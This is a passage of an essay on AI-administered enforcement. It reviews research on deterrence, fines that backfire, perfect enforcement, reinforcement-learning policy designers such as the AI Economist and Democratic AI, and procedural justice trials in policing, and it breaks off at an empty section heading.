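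A letter can change how likely people think they are to be caught without changing how many people the authority audits. Antinyan and Asatryan combined about a thousand estimates from some 70 randomized trials in which tax authorities sent people different messages. Without any message, about a quarter of the taxpayers complied.

| Message | Rise in compliance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simple reminder | 2.7 |
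| Reminder with a moral appeal | 4.1 |
| Reminder with a warning about audits or penalties | 5.9 |

Warnings did best, but almost half of their effect came from reminding people that they owed tax. The gains lasted a couple of months on average and were larger among people who were already late. The true effects may be smaller, because Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers had reported results selectively.

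Antinyan and Asatryan point out that people's sense of duty may be a very strong reason for paying taxes and yet be too deep-rooted for a letter to change. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that fear matters more than conscience. They suggest that a government that wants to strengthen people's sense of duty may have to provide better services or make sure that everyone else pays too.

### Random breath tests

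Police in Australia and New Zealand try to make the chance of detection feel high by stopping large numbers of drivers for breath tests, without needing to suspect them of anything. Cliff reports in *The Proven Power of Random Breath Testing* that police in the Australian state of Victoria doubled testing to more than 900,000 drivers between 1989 and 1992. Over the same period, the number of drivers who died with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 or more fell by about 60 per cent, from 114 to 45. Deaths rose again when testing declined in the late 1990s, and fell once police increased testing again.

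These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, so other changes could explain part of the fall. They are more convincing because deaths fell when testing increased and rose when it decreased. Cliff, who heads the Global Road Safety Partnership, stresses that the tests need to be visible, unpredictable and well publicized. Most drivers in one Australian survey thought they knew where and when police would test, and a driver who knows that can take another road.

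More checks don't always help much. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* (St. John, Dorward and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on patrols in nature reserves and finds that any deterrent effect is often small, local and brief. Rangers can't be everywhere in a large park, and some people hunt or gather wood there because they see no other way to meet their basic needs. In Becker's terms, their gain from breaking the rule exceeds any penalty the authority could decently impose. Steep fines also widen inequality. When managers count arrests, rangers may concentrate on people who are trying to meet basic needs, because they are easier to catch than organized poachers.

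### Fines that backfire

The best-known case of a penalty that reduced compliance comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested whether a fine would stop parents from collecting their children late. They first counted late arrivals for four weeks in 1998. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. The average number of late arrivals per centre each week was as follows.

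| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. A teacher had to wait with the child, so late parents were certain to be caught, and uncertainty about detection can't explain the result. The fine was small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour a babysitter earned. But even a small fine makes lateness more expensive, so on Becker's model it should have reduced lateness a little if nothing else changed.

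Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the fine also changed what parents believed. The contract didn't mention lateness, and a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would eventually expel the child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and parents still believed this after the fine ended. On this account, the result is consistent with Becker's model, because the fine replaced a vague but frightening penalty with a trivial one. The paper's title, "A Fine Is a Price", suggests another explanation. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. If so, the fine weakened their guilt, a motive that Becker's model leaves out.

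Critics soon questioned the result. Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who looked into how the study was done. He complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. A commenter in the blog discussion *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) adds that lateness varied widely from week to week in some centres, so four weeks may be too short to establish what was normal.

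Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) responded by repeating the study in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. They recorded each family's lateness and got the managers to agree to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine and stayed higher afterwards, with the largest rise among families that had often been late before. This answers some of the criticism, but the same two researchers did both studies. The blog comment also mentions a later attempt at replication using online surveys, in which respondents who imagined themselves as the parents said a fine would make them late less often. Such hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than the parents' actual behaviour, but they do count against treating the Haifa result as a general law.

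Gneezy and Rustichini didn't claim that fines always backfire, and they expected a very large fine to work. The Haifa daycares were also penalising late pickups for the first time, which parents had previously limited out of consideration or vague worry. Drivers already know that speeding carries a fine, which may be why tickets work on them. A penalty from an AI administrator is probably most likely to backfire when it is a small automatic charge for failing to do something people used to do out of courtesy, such as cancelling an appointment they can't keep.

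### When detection is nearly free

Human inspectors make detection expensive, so authorities have relied on heavy penalties and occasional checks. Software makes detection cheaper. For the cameras in Western Australia, checking one more car costs almost nothing. If an authority could detect every landlord who skipped a safety check, a penalty slightly above $400 would deter them as well as a $2,000 penalty does when just over 20 per cent are caught.

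People still have to know about the checks, because a hidden system could catch every offender without deterring any of them until the first penalties arrived. A review by the American research firm NSI (2025) ranks the speed of punishment below its certainty but above its severity. Software could be fast, but a camera that detects an offence at once does little good if the notice takes three weeks to arrive. Some Western Australian drivers collected several fines in a day, presumably because they committed the later offences before they knew about the first fine.

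As penalties deter more people, a larger share of the accusations will also be mistaken. Suppose software checks a million drivers, 2 per cent of whom are breaking a rule. It flags all 20,000 offenders but also wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent drivers, which adds 980 people. Fewer than 5 per cent of the flags are wrong. Now suppose fines reduce the share of drivers breaking the rule to 0.1 per cent. The same software flags 1,000 offenders and 999 innocent drivers, so half of the flags are wrong although its accuracy hasn't changed. An agency that cut its human reviewers because offences had fallen would do so just when each flag needed more careful review.

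Detection by software is also uneven, because it can check only what cameras or records show. In Denmark, the tax authority could see wages far better than self-reported income. A tax office that added AI to its existing records might get even better at catching employees' small mistakes but still miss most evasion.

### Perfect enforcement

Under perfect enforcement, an authority detects or prevents every breach of a rule. Becker's model provides a good argument for this, because penalties can be smaller when more offenders are caught. If inspectors catch one offending landlord in ten, that landlord's penalty has to exceed $4,000 to deter the others. If software catches all ten, each penalty needs to be only a little over $400. Full detection would also treat people more equally. When police can check only some people, they have to choose whom to check. If they patrol one neighbourhood more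 than another, they will catch more offenders there even if people in both offend equally often.

These gains depend on what the authority does with its new power. If it detects every violation but leaves the penalty at $2,000, a landlord who skips the check in five buildings will owe $10,000 after saving $2,000. He could expect to pay about $2,000 when the detection rate was 20 per cent. Legislators would have to lower the penalty, and an agency that depends on the revenue may not ask them to.

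An authority can also make a breach impossible instead of penalizing it. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (2026), the legal scholar Klaus Günther compares a speed bump, which a driver can still take too fast if he accepts damage to his car, with a device that slows the car whatever the driver wants. Günther criticizes perfect enforcement but concedes that it would be hard to object publicly to the aim of stopping drunk people from driving. For him the question is how far to take such methods.

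His first concern is the loss of discretion. No legislature can foresee every case in which applying a rule would be pointless or cruel, so rules depend on people with the judgement to make exceptions. A police officer can let off a driver who is rushing an injured child to hospital. Officers can also let off their friends, so losing some discretion would be an improvement. But a system that issues every penalty the rule allows also eliminates the good exceptions.

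Some legal scholars would solve this by making the rules more precise. Günther discusses their idea of a "micro-directive", a command that software works out for one person in one situation. A driver with twelve years' experience might have a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday afternoon, while the driver behind has a different one. Micro-directives could remove many unfair results, but they would weaken the argument from equal treatment. Citizens wouldn't know what the state demanded of anyone else, so they would struggle to tell whether it was treating them fairly or to join others in objecting. The agency running the software would also take over much of the legislature's work.

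Strict enforcement might also keep bad rules in place longer. Günther quotes the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's warning that perfect enforcement makes it harder for a society to build momentum to change unjust or unwise laws, and Lazar's point about the value of open disobedience supports that warning. But strict enforcement can also create opposition, as the seatbelt cameras did in Western Australia. Mulligan's warning therefore seems most serious for rules that burden a small or unpopular group, whose complaints a government can easily ignore.

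Günther also fears that people who never have to decide whether to obey will lose the ability to judge rules for themselves. He offers no measurements, and a driver whose car limits its speed still makes many other moral decisions. The fear is more plausible if automatic control spreads to most of daily life.

Finally, an authority that wants to catch every offender has to watch everyone, including the great majority who comply. The state then knows a lot about its citizens, while they may know little about what it collects or how it uses the data. Western Australia limits this by deleting camera images that show no suspected offence. That protects drivers only while the policy lasts, and a later government could keep the images without installing new cameras.

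## What happens when an AI is told to maximize a result

Maximizing outcomes is appealing because the system uses penalties only when they serve the rule's purpose. For example, an administrator that maximized road safety would have no reason to raise a speeding fine if the higher fine hardly changed how people drove.

### The case for judging authority by results

Instrumentalist theories of authority hold that good results are what justify government. The philosopher Richard Arneson, a leading defender of this view, argues that people should value democracy for what it produces and give it up if something else would reliably produce more justice. Political power is power over other people, and on this view nobody has a basic right to it. Similarly, parents may tell a small child what to do because this is good for the child, and they lose that authority if they use it badly.

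Raz also ties authority to the good it does, but his test is whether obeying helps a particular person act on her own reasons. An instrumentalist can instead add up the effects on everyone, so an authority could be legitimate even over people it makes worse off, if others gain enough.

The theory suits a learning system because such a system needs a goal it can score. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, see this as an advantage. Developers train many AI systems to minimize a "cost function", a formula that sets a penalty for each kind of error. To write one, an agency has to decide exactly what it wants and how much of one good it would give up for another. It can then publish the answer, whereas an official who weighs the same things in her head leaves no record. But Cuéllar and Huq also warn that engineers may make these judgements early in the design, where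 the people affected never see them.

### The AI Economist

Researchers have built several systems that govern real or simulated people to maximize an explicit score. None enforced a real law, but all decided who had to give up what. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained one to set income tax in a simulated economy. Four or ten workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Each house earned its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. At the start of each simulated year, the system, called the "planner", chose the tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The revenue was then shared equally among the workers.

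The workers and the planner both learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that raise its score. A worker's score rose with its money and fell with its effort. The planner had one of two scores. The first added up the workers' wellbeing and gave more weight to the poor. The second was

score = equality × total income

where equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. More exactly, equality is 1 − *G* × *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of workers and *G* is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. An invented example with four workers shows how the score trades one goal against the other.

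| | Coins held by each worker | Total | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 100 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Tax | 15, 15, 15, 35 | 80 | 0.75 | 60 |

The tax discourages work and costs the economy a fifth of its income, but the planner prefers it because the gain in equality outweighs the loss.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no tax, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates the best rates from how strongly people respond to tax. In a very simple economy, where the formula is known to be optimal, the planner set almost the same rates. In the full simulation with four workers, it beat the formula by 8 per cent on the first score and 12 per cent on the second, even though workers learned to shift their earnings between years to pay less tax.

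No people took part, and the simulated workers couldn't hide income from the planner, so it couldn't learn how to respond to evasion. In the Danish audits, hidden income was the main problem wherever the tax authority had only the taxpayer's own report.

The result also depends on the choice of score. In the example above, a planner scored only on total income would choose no tax, because that yields 100 coins instead of 80. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the project, lists other possible scores, including one that counts only the poorest worker. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the published results depend on the score used. In the experiment, the Saez formula always beat the US schedule on the first score but often lost to it on the second.

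Neither score depends on who ends up with what, or why. Suppose the tax office in the example mixed up two files and moved 20 coins from the worker who had 35 to a worker who had 15. The four workers would still hold 15, 15, 15 and 35 coins, and the score would still be 60. Frequent mistakes like this would eventually lower the score by discouraging work, but the planner would have no reason to correct a rare one, and the worker who lost the money would have no way to complain.

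She would also struggle to get an explanation of her ordinary tax bill. With four workers, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and much lower rates just above and below. Zheng and colleagues concede they can't give an intuitive explanation of the planner's tax schedules, and they say their results are not ready for use as real policy.

### Training a system to win votes

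Researchers can let the people who live under a rule judge it, instead of choosing a definition of welfare themselves. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to design a rule that players would vote for. In their experiments, 4,776 people played in groups of four for real money. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins each depending on the group. Everyone chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. A "referee" then divided the fund among the players.

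Training with live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers first used data from about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks that imitated how people played. Under a simple model of voting, each virtual player tended to favour whichever referee had paid it more relative to the coins it started with. The system then learned, through reinforcement learning, to win as many of these simulated votes as possible.

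New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule for ten rounds each, without knowing which was which, then voted on which to use in the final rounds. A lottery chose the rule, and each rule's chance of winning equaled its share of the group's votes, so a rule with only one vote still had a one-in-four chance.

| Rival to the AI's rule | How the rival divided the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
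|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally, whatever each player gave | 66% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player gave | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of her own coins each player gave | about 54% |
| "Rational" AI rule | As learned from simulated players who only maximized their own earnings | 57% |
| Human referees | As 61 trained people chose, at £2 for each vote they won | 63% |

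The AI's rule mostly paid people according to the share of their coins they gave, so giving both of 2 coins counted for about as much as giving all 10. This favoured the poorer players at the expense of the richest, but the rule paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The system learned, without being told, to penalize people who gave little and benefited from others' contributions, because doing so won votes. In the groups with the greatest inequality, the AI's rule lost its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule.

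In unequal groups, the "rational" rule failed because it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The richest player soon stopped contributing, so there was less to share and the poorer players lost too. The richest player was protected from the majority only because the others needed her money. Someone who claims a benefit has no such protection, because she can't withhold anything that would lower the agency's score.

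### Whether winning votes amounts to legitimacy

These votes had some advantages over ordinary elections because the players had experienced both rules and their choice affected their pay. The players also had a little control over the rules they played under, which may be why participation matters.

The players could choose between two referees that the researchers had picked, but they couldn't propose a third, discuss the choice or challenge a payout they thought was wrong. They could leave the game, but the main analysis excluded games with missing data, so a player who quit in disgust didn't count against the referee. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the researchers behind these experiments, calls training on votes "only a limited version of democracy" because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

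The votes were also better evidence of players' self-interest than of anyone's right to rule. In a questionnaire after the vote, players said which referee they thought was fairer, which would be better for everyone and which would be better for them. All three answers predicted how people had voted, but the answer about personal benefit was by far the strongest predictor. A rule can win this kind of vote by paying the majority well. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" and reject the idea that their work supports "AI government". They think the method finds policies that people might like, and that human policymakers should decide whether to adopt them.

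The system trained on predictions of how people would vote, and those predictions were accurate enough that an agency using the method might also be tempted to skip the vote. But a government that correctly predicts it would win an election still has to hold one, because a forecast gives people no chance to change their minds or refuse.

### Managing a shared resource

A later experiment dropped the votes and had the system maximize what people earned. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) built a game around a pool of 200 units that, like a fishery, couldn't recover once it was empty. Each round, a "manager" handed out units from the pool to four players, who kept as many as they liked and returned the rest. The returned units grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could never exceed 200.

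A group that received 100 units and returned about 71 would restore the full 100, because 71.4 × 1.4 is about 100. Everyone could therefore keep about 29 per cent indefinitely. But each player earned more in the short run by keeping everything and relying on the others to return units.

The researchers trained the AI manager to maximize the total that all players kept over 40 rounds. As in the voting study, they trained it against imitations of human players, this time based on 537 games. In all, 4,952 people took part. In the first experiment, 40 groups played under the AI and 40 under each of three simple rules.

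Under equal shares, players took advantage of each other, and only 5 per cent of groups kept the pool going to the end. Shares in proportion to what each player had last returned kept 60 per cent of the pools going, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing in one round got nothing in the next, so she had nothing to return and could never rejoin. An even mixture of the two rules kept 30 per cent of the pools going. The AI kept 65 per cent going, and in over half of those, all four players were still taking part. Under the AI, players earned about 150 per cent more in total than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal.

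The AI achieved this partly by forgiving players quickly. When the pool was low, it cut off players who gave little back, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. This is good evidence for the instrumentalist, because the researchers hadn't asked for mercy or equality, and the system still learned that short penalties worked better than permanent ones. A welfare agency makes the mistake the AI learned to avoid when it stops a claimant's money until she can't afford the bus to a job interview.

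Still, the AI forgave people only because doing so raised the total. Another system that Tacchetti and colleagues describe could pay to reward or penalize simulated players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It began by rewarding cooperation. As more players cooperated, the rewards became expensive, so it switched to penalizing those who didn't, without considering what anyone deserved.

Players in the shared-resource game couldn't vote, talk to each other or appeal. The manager received data on how much each player returned, but not on her reasons. If a player failed to respond in time, the software recorded whatever amount her slider showed. Someone with a bad internet connection could therefore have lost her next payment because of an amount she hadn't chosen. The researchers discarded the roughly 10 per cent of games in which a player dropped out.

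### When the higher score was less popular

Koster and colleagues then studied what the AI manager did and wrote a simple rule to imitate it. The rule mixed equal and proportional shares, with the weight on equal shares given by

*w* = (*R*/200)^22

where *R* is the number of units in the pool. At 180 units, *w* is about 0.1, so the rule divides nearly everything according to what people returned. At 195 units, *w* is about 0.57, and more than half goes out in equal shares. The manager is strict until the pool is nearly full and then lets everybody back in.

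In a second experiment, this rule earned players about as much as the AI did and left them more equal. The researchers then trained a new version of the AI on more games and tested it and the simple rule on 80 groups each. The new AI produced higher total earnings, which was its objective, but less equality. Players preferred the simple rule, rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

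This seems to be a clear case of a system that scored better but was judged worse by the people it governed. But the comparison wasn't quite even. The instructions explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the AI's goal, which was for all players to make as much money as possible. Players may have disliked the AI's decisions, the lack of explanation, or both. In each case, total earnings left out something that mattered to them.

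The simple rule also suggests a safer way to use outcome maximization. An agency could let a system search for a good policy in simulation, work out why it succeeds, and then adopt a plain version that officials can explain and legislators can amend. In this experiment, the plain version reduced earnings little, if at all. But Zheng and colleagues found signs of a trade-off between simplicity and welfare in the AI Economist, so an agency can't assume a good plain version always exists.

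*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to simulated populations in which neighbours share many small pools. Its planner can influence behaviour only indirectly, by deciding how to divide what each pool produces.

### Can the score include fair treatment?

Defenders of outcome maximization could reply that if fair treatment matters, the objective should include what these systems leave out. The planner's score could fall whenever it took money from someone who didn't owe it, and the manager's could rise whenever it heard a player's explanation. In the voting study, Koster and colleagues mention that designers could combine votes with "hard or soft constraints" that encourage fairness or protect particular groups, though they don't endorse the idea.

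A soft constraint counts each violation as a loss, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. Suppose a housing authority counts each wrongful penalty as a loss of $5,000. Its system has established that a landlord carried out his safety check, but it calculates that a widely reported penalty against him would scare other landlords into preventing $8,000 worth of harm, so the score favours penalizing him. The authority could raise the loss to $50,000, but the score would still favour a wrongful penalty that prevented $60,000 worth of harm. Only an unlimited loss would protect him in every case, and that amounts to a prohibition.

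An objective can give limited weight to the risk of mistaken penalties and still forbid the system to penalize anyone it believes has complied. This answers the defender's objection that giving wrongful penalties unlimited weight would make enforcement impossible. The defender is right that any authority that penalizes people will sometimes penalize the wrong person, and that it could avoid this risk only by letting everyone off. A road authority has to decide how many wrong fines it will risk for each life saved, and giving wrong fines a limited weight is a reasonable way to do that. But penalizing the landlord would not be a mistake, because the system knows he is innocent. A single total can't separate mistaken penalties from knowing ones, because it counts the same loss for both.

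Adding up fair treatment also leaves out whom the authority owes it to. A system scored on the number of hearings held would score higher by canceling one claimant's hearing if this freed enough staff time to hold two others. That may be unavoidable in an emergency. Otherwise, the claimant could reasonably object that the agency owed her a hearing and that other people's hearings don't make up for it.

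Fairness is also hard to measure. The shared-resource study asked people for ratings, but its instructions explained the less popular manager less fully, so the ratings may partly reflect the instructions. An agency that rewarded its system for high fairness ratings might get better explanations of the same decisions. Better explanations are useful, but they don't help someone who was wrongly penalized.

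Even a committed instrumentalist, who holds that only results matter in the end, has reason to forbid the system from penalizing a landlord it knows to be innocent. She could accept the argument so far and still object that if the penalty really would prevent much greater harm, refusing to impose it sacrifices the people who would suffer that harm. But the system has to estimate the harm. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models of human behaviour can be quite poor outside the conditions they learned from, and a penalty against someone known to be innocent is presumably far outside them. The landlord's neighbours might react by hiding from inspectors instead of checking their boilers. A system free to make such exceptions would sometimes make them because of a bad forecast.

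## Does fair treatment raise compliance?

If fair treatment made people more willing to follow rules, an agency would have less need to choose between treating people well and getting results. Even an administrator judged only on compliance would have a reason to explain its decisions and listen to people. The American psychologist Tom Tyler has argued for more than three decades that fair treatment has this effect, and his ideas have shaped police reform in the United States. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* (Thacher, 2019) notes that a presidential task force in 2015 described procedural justice as "the guiding principle" for such reform.

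Nearly all the evidence concerns human police officers. It applies to an AI administrator only if people respond to software much as they respond to officers, which is a separate question.

### Tyler's theory

According to Tyler, fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate and feel that they ought to obey it, so they comply even when nobody is watching. Suppose two people each lose a week's benefit for missing an appointment. One gets a letter that states the amount. The other gets a phone call where she can explain what happened, and then a letter with the reasons for the decision. Tyler's theory predicts that the second person will think better of the agency, although she lost just as much money, and will therefore be more likely to keep her next appointment and follow the agency's other rules.

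According to the theory, people care about fair treatment because they infer their standing in the community from it. An official who won't let people speak implies that their standing is low. Legitimacy here means perceived legitimacy, which researchers usually measure by asking people whether they feel obliged to obey an authority and whether they trust it.

Tyler offers the theory as an alternative to relying on penalties. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, accept that deterrence can work but think people often overstate its effect. They cite research in which perceived legitimacy influenced compliance at least as strongly as fear of punishment. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that a threat works only while the authority keeps watching. Threats can also weaken people's own reasons for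 complying, as the fines may have done in the Haifa day-care centres, so the authority then has to watch even more closely.

Some rules, such as those against murder and driving on the wrong side of the road, hardly need this kind of support because few people want to break them. Tyler and Mentovich say that legitimacy is disputed more when a rule restricts something that people enjoy or find useful and don't consider wrong in itself. Many of the rules an AI administrator might apply are like this, including speed limits and deadlines for reporting a change of income.

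### The Chicago study

Tyler set out the theory in his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which draws on a survey of Chicago residents. *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991) describes the survey. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 people and talked to each for about 25 minutes. A year later they interviewed 804 of them again. To study the effect of real encounters, Tyler used only people who had dealt with the police or the courts and had something at stake, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second.

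Whether people said they obeyed the law depended most on whether they believed that breaking it was morally wrong and that the authorities were legitimate. Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can influence it more easily than people's morals. People's views of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the police and courts had used fair procedures. They judged those procedures largely by things other than the result, such as whether they had been able to state their case.

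The second round of interviews is the study's main strength. If someone thinks less of the police after a bad encounter than she did a year earlier, her upbringing or temperament can't easily explain the change. But Hamilton warns that other statistical models might have fitted the answers as well as Tyler's did. The results that compare the same people over time also had the study's smallest samples.

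The study also relied on what people said about themselves over the telephone. Someone who respects the law may be more reluctant to admit breaking it, which would make legitimacy look more powerful than it is. Later research on Dutch drivers suggests that this is a problem. The results largely matched Tyler's when drivers reported their own compliance, but differed in important ways when the researchers used evidence of how drivers had actually behaved.

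Hamilton also questions how far fair procedures can make up for bad results. Revolutionary leaders usually complain about who gets what, and she suggests that people who are short of potatoes may not be satisfied with the freedom to talk about them. Similarly, a welfare claimant who can't pay her rent may take little comfort from a courteous refusal.

### Correlation and cause

Many researchers have since run similar surveys. A 2019 meta-analysis combined 64 studies covering 95 separate samples. Respondents who thought the authorities treated people fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate and to comply with the law, and those who saw the authorities as legitimate were also more likely to comply.

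The meta-analysis then estimated how much of the link between fair treatment and compliance was direct and how much ran through perceived legitimacy. Across all the studies, both routes were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce links that strong. In the longitudinal studies, which question the same people more than once, fair treatment still predicted perceived legitimacy and legitimacy still predicted compliance, but the direct link between fair treatment and compliance was not significant.

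Tyler argues that fair treatment raises compliance by making an authority seem more legitimate, so this result is less damaging to his theory than it may seem. It does suggest that an agency shouldn't expect fair treatment to increase compliance unless the treatment also changes what people think of the agency. However, the results varied widely between studies, and a link that holds over time can still have another cause.

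Surveys show that perceived fairness, perceived legitimacy and compliance are correlated, but they don't show that a policy of treating people more fairly would make them comply more. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made this criticism of the whole field in a 2017 essay. They reached a similar conclusion after looking at newer evidence in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020).

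The influence could also run the other way. Someone who already respects the police may see a curt officer as businesslike. Someone who often shoplifts may prefer to think the police are unfair, because that makes shoplifting easier to excuse. Perhaps neither belief causes the other. Someone raised among people who trusted the police might think well of officers and stay out of trouble, however officers treated her.

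Researchers had already debated this question about the US Supreme Court. According to *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice*, Gibson argued in 1989 that seeing the court as fair did not affect whether people complied with its unpopular rulings. Tyler and Rasinski replied in 1991 that it had an indirect effect, by making the court seem more legitimate. Gibson then questioned whether people saw the court as legitimate because they thought it was fair, or the reverse.

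*Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner, Cohn and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people's earlier opinions determine what they see as fair. The researchers used a long-running study of New Hampshire adolescents, who in previous years had answered questions about the police and their own delinquency. Almost 400 of them then read a story in which a teenager asks a police officer for a permit to do something the law restricts. The officer always refuses, but the researchers randomly varied whether the officer let the teenager speak first and whether the officer was impartial.

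Participants' ratings of the officer's fairness depended almost entirely on what the officer did. Those who had respected the police in earlier surveys did not rate the officer as fairer, as they would have if people simply saw what they expected to see. More delinquent participants gave lower ratings in some comparisons, but without a clear pattern. The officer's perceived legitimacy depended on the officer's behaviour and also on what participants had thought of the police up to 31 months before.

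This is good evidence that people notice fair treatment when they read about it, whatever they already think of the police. But participants in the experiment had no rule to obey, and Trinkner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether fair treatment causes compliance, which is Nagin and Telep's central point.

Studies that follow the same people over several years have been less favourable to Tyler. In *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020) used seven rounds of interviews with 1,354 young offenders to compare each person's views at different times. People who thought the police were fairer than they usually did rarely went on to see them as more legitimate than usual. Most of the link between perceived fairness and legitimacy came from stable differences between people, some of whom consistently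 rated the police higher on both.

*The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) found something similar in three rounds of surveys with 617 people, most of them from high-crime areas of Baltimore. Their views on police fairness had little effect on whether they later felt obliged to obey. There was some sign that people who felt obliged to obey went on to judge the police as fairer, but only between the second and third rounds.

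These studies weaken the case for the first part of Tyler's theory, that fair treatment creates legitimacy. They don't refute it, because an encounter could change someone's view for a few weeks and the effect could be gone by the next interview. Tyler largely accepted that there were too few experiments in policing, but he argued that experiments in other settings were enough to justify reform.

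### Roadside trials in Queensland and Scotland

The first randomized field trial of procedural justice in policing took place at random breath tests in Queensland, Australia. Mazerolle, Bennett, Antrobus and Eggins (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly divided 60 roadside operations into two equal groups. In one group, officers tested drivers as usual, which took about 30 seconds per stop. The officer asked the driver to blow into the device and let her go if the result was negative.

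In the other operations, officers followed a script that covered the four elements of procedural justice. They greeted the driver, explained the operation and said they had stopped her at random. They asked for her views and invited questions. At the end they gave her a newsletter and thanked her for something she was doing right, such as wearing a seatbelt. The trial covered more than 20,000 stops, and drivers in both groups received a paper survey.

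Drivers who heard the script were 1.24 times more likely to say that their views on drinking and driving had changed. They were also more satisfied with the police and reported slightly more compliance during the stop. Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by how much individuals typically vary, was 0.18 for satisfaction and 0.07 for compliance. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

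If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.07 means that a random driver who heard the script would report more compliance than a random driver who didn't about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the script had no effect. The driver who heard the script would report more satisfaction about 55 times in 100.

The compliance result is also hard to interpret because it relies on drivers' own reports of how they behaved during the stop. Drivers at a roadblock with several officers present will nearly always do as they're asked, so a script has little room to improve their behaviour. The survey didn't measure whether they drank less the next time they had to drive home. Few drivers returned it, but the response rate was about the same in both groups, so the script doesn't seem to have affected who replied.

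The script also made each stop longer. In a pilot, 300 scripted stops filled a standard four-hour operation and tired the officers. Road deaths in Victoria fell as police tested more drivers, so a longer conversation could do more harm than good if it meant testing fewer people. Software could explain a decision to any number of people at little extra cost, but a person or program would still have to consider their replies.

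Police in Scotland tried a similar approach during a road safety campaign in December 2013 and January 2014. Officers at some sites received a checklist of messages to include when they stopped a driver, and a leaflet to hand out. Officers at matched sites carried on as before, and researchers surveyed drivers before and after the change. According to *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, drivers' trust in the officers who stopped them and satisfaction with how those officers behaved both fell at the checklist sites relative to the matched sites. The checklist had no significant effect on trust in the police generally or on their perceived legitimacy. The main analysis didn't cover compliance.

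The two trials may have had different results because they replaced different kinds of stop. In Queensland the ordinary stop was abrupt, so almost any explanation would have been an improvement. A Scottish officer who already talked naturally to drivers may have sounded stiff when working through a list. *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality* (Pósch, 2018) describes the Scottish trial as an implementation failure, meaning that the officers didn't deliver the treatment as planned.

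Pósch still found support for Tyler when he analysed the same trial in another way. The encounter affected drivers' views of police legitimacy partly through how fairly they thought the officers had treated them. He also ran several experiments with people recruited online in Britain and the United States, in which fair treatment affected compliance with the law partly through people's sense of a duty to obey. Since participants were answering questions online, compliance here presumably meant what they said they would do.

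If the Scottish officers never treated drivers fairly, we can learn little from the trial about the effects of fair treatment. But agencies can only encourage fair treatment through instructions and training, and in Scotland the instructions made drivers feel worse treated. If an AI administrator adds the same courteous paragraph to every demand, the result may be more like the Scottish checklist than a conversation.

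In *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2013) reviewed a wider range of police programmes and found better results. They included any programme in which officers used at least one element of procedural justice when talking to the public. On average, people reported more satisfaction, confidence, cooperation and compliance. Perceived legitimacy also rose, but this was the only change that wasn't statistically significant.

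That is a strange result if legitimacy is what produces compliance. One possible explanation is that the programmes often combined respectful conversation with other police work, which could have affected compliance separately. The programmes also varied, and researchers measured legitimacy in different ways.

### The three-city trial

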